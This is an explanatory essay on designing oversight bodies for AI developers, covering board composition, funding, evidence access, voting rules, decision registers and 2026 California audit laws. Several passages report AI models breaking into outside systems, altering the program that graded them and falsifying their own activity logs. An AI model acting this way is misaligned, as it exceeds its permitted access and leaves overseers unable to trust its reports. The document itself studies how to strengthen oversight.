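Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company uses principles or advisers mainly to improve its image. For example, a company might ask a respected philosopher to discuss fairness after deciding to sell a product, then cite her advice when criticized. Even sincere participation can mislead people about how much they control. Huang and colleagues warned that their method did not cover a company's governance decisions and could distract from the need for public input into them.

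The best argument for joining a council that has no veto comes from former members of Axon's advisory council. They knew that their role was advisory, but they could see products before release and tell legislators what companies were planning. For several years they thought they had made the company's products less harmful. If they had refused to join because they lacked a veto, Axon might have added facial recognition sooner, and fewer people would have been able to object to the drones.

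Axon's board also published two annual reports while it was still advising the company, so its members could make their views public without resigning. Members of a confidential panel must either stay silent to keep their access or speak out and probably lose it.

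## What does an oversight body need to keep working?

Axon's ethics board could only advise, but bodies with votes and contracts have also failed, often for practical reasons. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had a contract but could not protect their own seats. Anyone who founds an oversight body for an AI project has to settle several practical matters, starting with who its first members will be.

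### The first members and their authority

Rival groups will treat a body's first ruling as partisan if only one of them picked its members. Google's AI council lasted nine days partly because staff rejected one appointee. Some arbitration services avoid this problem by letting each side strike names from a shared list. Suppose investors, staff and outside groups draw up a list of fifteen candidates, and each of the three may strike three names. At least six candidates remain, enough for a body of five and one reserve. However, each group will strike the most forceful candidates, so the body may begin with members who are acceptable to everyone but not much respected.

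Founders can also decide in advance which kinds of expertise the body must include. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a body of five to seven people to judge what AI developers publish about who controls their decisions. One member each would come from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. No developer or fund being judged would have a seat. The proposal leaves open who would choose the first members, and rivals would fight over that choice.

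The oversight body also needs powers that management cannot repeal, because an owner who can rewrite the bylaws can remove an inconvenient overseer without breaking any rule. A founder can write the body's powers into the company's charter, require the body's consent to any change, and give it the right to sue. These protections would also make a badly drafted power hard to repeal.

A company's own safety policy is a poor substitute for enforceable rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from other dangerous industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development, and no overseer could enforce wording that vague. It was also unclear who had the final decision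 or a veto. Some developers had weakened their commitments without explaining why. The scores cover only what companies wrote and don't measure what they do.

A contract with an outside supervisor is firmer, but a developer facing an order to halt years of work might withdraw from it, restructure, or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers refuse to deal with a developer that has no supervisor. Large developers could afford supervision more easily than small ones, so the proposal might also reduce competition.

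### Money, staff and evidence

If management controls an oversight body's budget, it can cut off the body's funding. Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation during their dispute. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose funding their independent body from a pool, with no contributor supplying more than 20% and two years of funding committed before the body makes its first judgement. That limit requires at least five contributors. If one of the five left, the other four could cover only 80% of the budget, so the plan also draws on large investors.

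A body that oversees a single company could have an endowment. If it costs $20 million a year to run and can safely spend 4% of its endowment annually, it needs $500 million, or 0.05% of the value of a company worth $1 trillion. The company could not take the money back if the body proved useless. The body should also hire its own staff, because analysts on loan from the company will eventually go back to working for managers they have criticised.

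Even a rich and powerful body cannot oversee a project properly if it hears only about the tests that management mentions. Anthropic's trustees can ask for information, but they have to know what to ask for. It would be better for the body to receive test results and incident reports at the same time as management, including reports of incidents that managers consider minor. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. An overseer who was told only about incidents that managers thought serious would have heard nothing about that traffic for two months.

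Full access would give an oversight body more material than its directors could read. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. If each incident appeared in a single transcript, a director who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 3% chance of finding any of them. The body would need software and staff to search the material. Employees might also write less frankly if they knew that outsiders would read their reports.

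### Competence, secrets and conflicts of interest

Directors who cannot interpret a test may mistake a good score for safety. In OpenAI's July incident, models altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. A competent overseer would ask who controlled the logs before considering the score. At NASA, a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that could endanger astronauts. An AI oversight body could employ engineers with the same independence, but they would duplicate some of the company's work, and many qualified people have worked for an AI developer or hope to, which could bias their judgment.

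Management will withhold its most sensitive evidence from a body that might leak it. The body could let two cleared members and their engineers see how a model broke into a network and show the others only the result. The others would then have to trust those two. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a company keep a record's content secret but never its existence, and would require the company to state a reason and a time limit for anything it withheld.

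Members also need protection from lawsuits. Victims may sue a director who approves a release that injures thousands of people, and investors may sue her for blocking a release. Without protection, sensible people will decline to serve, and those who serve may choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. The company can pay for insurance that it cannot cancel and that lasts for some years after she leaves. Insurance gives directors less reason to be careful, so it should exclude deliberate wrongdoing.

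Money and career hopes can influence an oversight body's members even when nobody threatens to sue. At Anthropic, a director chosen by the trust holds shares, and a trustee left for a senior job at the company. Barring members from owning shares, and from joining the company for two years after they leave the body, would remove both temptations, but it would also shrink the pool of candidates and raise the pay needed to attract them.

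A member with a conflict of interest should stay out of the vote, but this can change the result. On the hypothetical board of nine, releasing a failed model needs eight votes. If one member withdrew, each remaining member would have a veto, and if two withdrew, release would be impossible. Naming substitutes in advance would solve this, though each is one more person to vet, brief and trust with secrets.

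### Emergencies and empty seats

A committee that meets every three months cannot act quickly enough when criminals are using a model, so somebody on call needs the authority to order a short stop alone, as any member of the invented board could. The risk is that a false alarm might cut off a hospital that relies on the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let only their independent body extend an emergency stop. They would also give the company a quick appeal and publish the name of anyone who overrode the stop, along with their reasons.

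They would also review the supervisor's decisions not to act. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had been concerned about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Vacancies can disable an oversight body as completely as a rule change can. When the last independent directors of Ben & Jerry's left, nobody remained who had the right to choose their successors. If seven members serve staggered three-year terms, only two or three leave in a normal year. The rules should also name an outsider, such as a court, to fill any seat that stays empty for 60 days. However, members may dislike the outsider's choice, and regular turnover removes people soon after they have learned how the company works.

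Under the plan in *Who Can Say No?*, only a majority of the other members could remove a member. This protects members from management but not from one another. On a body of seven, any four who always voted together could remove the other three one at a time. The rules could require an arbitrator to find misconduct first, but that would also make it harder to remove a member who was merely lazy.

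### Seventy-two hours before a launch

Suppose the company with the failed model plans to launch it at noon on Friday, and the test report arrives at noon on Tuesday. The board has four outside members, three investor representatives and two staff representatives. The head of product argues that the company should record the test as a pass because the model broke into the network only because the tester gave it an unusual hint. If the company recorded a pass, a release would need five votes instead of eight.

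| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, noon | The head of safety testing sends the result to all nine directors and the method to two cleared directors. The launch goes on hold. |
| Tuesday, 6 pm | Two directors order an outside laboratory to repeat the test without the hint. The head of product submits her objection in writing. |
| Thursday, noon | The laboratory reports to the whole board. |
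| Thursday, 6 pm | The directors question both managers and vote, in person or over a secure line. |
| Friday, noon | The launch goes ahead only if the board has approved it. |

The laboratory runs the test twenty times, and the model breaks in three times. The failure stands, so the release needs eight votes. The investors, the staff and two outside members vote to launch with extra filters, while the other two outside members vote against. The seven votes in favor are one short, so the company holds the model back. If management had been free to record the test as a pass, the release would have needed only five votes and gone ahead. The power to classify a test can therefore matter more than several seats on the board.

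The quorum should equal the number of votes required, which is eight for a failed model and five for one that passed. Suppose the company instead set a quorum of seven for every meeting. If five directors supported releasing a model that had passed and four opposed it, the four could block the release by not attending.

If the laboratory cannot finish by Thursday, the test counts as a failure until somebody shows otherwise. If the directors disagree, both sides write down their reasons. Management may bring the proposal back once it has retrained the model or has new test results, but it may not call repeated votes to wear the directors down. The delay lets the competitor launch first, and the company loses sales it may never recover.

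If the model were already in public use, management or any one director could take it offline under the board's emergency rules. Customers with legitimate uses would lose the model too, so the company should keep an older one ready to replace it.

### A register of decisions

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers keep a decision register so that an investigator could find out a month later, for example, who had tried to call the failed test a pass. Before acting on an important decision, a company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made the decision, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The company would later add what happened.

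The supervisor would read the whole record. The public would see a summary showing who was responsible for the decision, whether anyone had challenged it, and the outcome. Challengers' names would stay private so that junior employees could object safely, but the name of anyone who overrode a warning would be public.

The register would record releases and the choices that lead up to them, such as which tests to run and which incidents to call minor, because hundreds of these choices can make a release almost inevitable. Every AI agent (a system that keeps acting on a standing instruction) would need an entry with a named owner, a one-line purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date.

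A register only provides information, so the plan also puts a supervisor with the power to stop some activities inside each developer. The supervisor's team would have the same access as employees and would receive outside funding. It could stop very large training runs, releases of very capable models, and agents working outside a closed test environment. It would raise concerns with a named manager, then the company's board, then the independent body, with a time limit at each step.

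Developers would also publish how long each model took to build and how long outsiders took to review it. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months, and an outside team needs six months to review each one. After two years, the company has built six models and the team has reviewed three. The authors call this backlog "review debt". They admit that companies will manipulate both figures, and that a long review can still be a bad one.

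A developer could publish its register and its two figures next week without anyone's agreement. The power to stop work would come later, by contract, and would take effect only once enough developers had signed for none to be alone in slowing down. According to the paper, that power would eventually need a law.

The evidence for the plan is thin, consisting of fifty older practices, from football refereeing to bank supervision, which the authors describe as illustrations and not as proof that the same methods would work for AI. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could gain if companies adopted the idea. But the register would take little effort to try, and it would have shown whether OpenAI's safety committee had any part in the company's 2026 pauses.

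### A safety committee that the law requires

Unlike Rosenbacke and colleagues, who would start with voluntary publication, Fan and Nguyen would start with the law. They argue that the structures AI companies designed for themselves have not worked. Their main evidence is a series of resignations at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team responsible for controlling future AI systems, left in May 2024. Several others who worked on safety or spoke out about it had left in the previous six months.

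Fan and Nguyen propose that state corporate law require every AI start-up to have a board committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. The committee would recommend rules, require regular audits and monitor whether management complied. Fan and Nguyen accept that this would take money from start-ups that need it to build models, but they think the danger justifies the expense.

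Their precedent is the audit, pay and nominating committees at publicly traded companies. It is weaker than it looks, because the passage they quote from the federal regulation only requires companies to state whether they have such committees. Stock exchanges impose most of the requirements to have them, and these don't bind a private start-up because it isn't listed. A state could impose the requirement by statute, but a start-up could then incorporate in another state.

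The proposal would meet two of an oversight body's needs, since management could not repeal the committee and its members would understand the tests. It would not protect the members' seats, because whoever elected the other directors would also elect these three. In a start-up, that usually means founders and investors. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association could publish a list of candidates, which would give investors some influence over who checks the companies they own.

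The committee would also only make recommendations to the full board. On a board of nine, the other six members could outvote the committee's three, and the company could release the failed model the next day. Still, the committee would be an improvement at many developers. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

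### What outsiders gained in September 2026

Within three weeks in September 2026, AI companies and governments announced several kinds of outside check.

| Measure | Date | Legal force | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Promised from 12 September | The companies' word, unless a contract follows | Information |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September | Voluntary | Nothing they can enforce |
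| California's SB 813 | Signed 9 September | Binding on the state and its approved verifiers; developers need not hire one | Information, if a developer agrees to an audit |
| California's AB 1405 | Signed 9 September | Binding on auditors from 2029 | More reliable audits |
| California's Executive Order N-9-26 | Signed 18 September | Binding on state agencies | Earlier deadlines and a study of stronger rules |

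None of these measures gives an outsider the power to stop a training run or a release. The embedded evaluators come closest to the work. Dario Amodei promised them permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervisors, whom Anthropic cites as its template, have three advantages beyond access. The bank cannot stop paying them, they can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and they can block what a bank wants to do. If a company releases a model that failed its evaluation, an evaluator without these powers can at most tell the public.

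President Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. AP reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. If a company carried out the accord fully, its own directors might gain power over management, but no court would make the company comply.

California's laws are binding, but they place more requirements on auditors than on developers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry should not "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Yet the companion law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to have an audit or hire a verifier. A verifier may charge the company it assesses market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but the company can still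 choose the verifier it expects to be most lenient.

Earlier drafts of SB 813 went much further and would have let private bodies, approved by the state's attorney general, certify AI models and withdraw the certificates (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). In a lawsuit over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a similar exchange, in which developers who accepted private oversight would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This protection would give developers a reason to volunteer, but a hospital attacked by criminals using a model could lose its claim against the developer.

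In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says courts may count an audit in the company's favour, though the wording is unclear. An audit could also count against a company that had read about a danger and ignored it.

AB 1405 bars auditors from checking their own earlier work or anything they were responsible for at the company in the past twelve months. Each audit report must list faults and remedies and state whether the company followed its own safety standards. A director who already has the power to order an audit would gain the most from these rules. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared that separate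 state rules would multiply.

An earlier California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety policy and report certain serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. A developer that breaks its own policy faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to Stelling and colleagues. If a release would earn $2 billion, the maximum fine for one violation would be 0.05% of that.

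In California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom cited AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures. The order brought forward the deadline for publishing the verifiers' entry requirements to May 2027. It also asked for advice on four stronger rules. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, these might require developers to accept verifiers inside their laboratories, have their safety reports checked, build a "kill switch" for advanced models, and report incidents in which they lost control of a system.

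The order does not require a kill switch, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The officials had until 16 November to give their advice. Under the proposal, a verifier would check that the switch worked. Unless the law also gave someone outside the company the right to use it, management would still control the switch.

### Can one careful developer contain the rest?

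Even an oversight body with every power it needs controls only one developer. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, a paper in *Management Science*, uses an economic model to examine whether one careful developer could protect the public from its competitors. The model assumes, in the careful developer's favour, that the risks of AGI are real, that a safe version is possible, and that some funders will pay for it even if another investment would earn more.

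The paper concludes that the careful developer would still fail to minimise the harm from unrestricted products that profit-seeking firms might release. Once those products exist, the developer can keep people from using them only by competing, which is prohibitively expensive. It therefore does not prevent firms from developing them.

An example with invented numbers shows how the cost could become so high. Suppose a safe model is worth $100 a year to each user, an unrestricted one is worth $130, and either costs $20 to supply. The profit-seeking firm can cut its price to $20, which leaves each user $110 better off. To match that, the careful developer has to pay each user $10 to take its model. Including the supply cost, it loses $30 per user, which equals the extra value of the unrestricted model. With a billion users, that is $30 billion a year.

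This result depends on users preferring the unrestricted model. If users valued both models equally, the careful developer could compete without a subsidy. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect hospitals and banks to prefer a supplier whose decisions they can defend to a regulator, but only if buyers ask the right questions. Criminals will still want the unrestricted model, so the hospital could remain exposed to them even if the careful developer won 99% of the market.

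The law could change the result more reliably. If liability or licence terms added $30 per user to the cost of the unrestricted model, its advantage in the example would disappear. An enforced ban would remove the model from legal sale. The paper's conclusion therefore supports rules that cover every developer, and gives only limited reason to doubt the value of oversight within a single developer.

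Developers could also agree among themselves to hold back unrestricted models, so that a careful developer would not be acting alone. Ball warns that companies may break competition law if they share safety information directly, so the government or a private oversight body would have to act as an intermediary. The agreement would not cover developers who refused to sign.

The model also concerns harm from competitors' products, but a developer can cause harm by itself before it sells anything, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 2% chance a year of a serious accident in testing. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 9.6%. If an oversight body removed the risk at one developer, the chance would fall to 7.8%, even if the other four changed nothing. The body would do less to prevent misuse, because a criminal could use a competitor's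 model instead.
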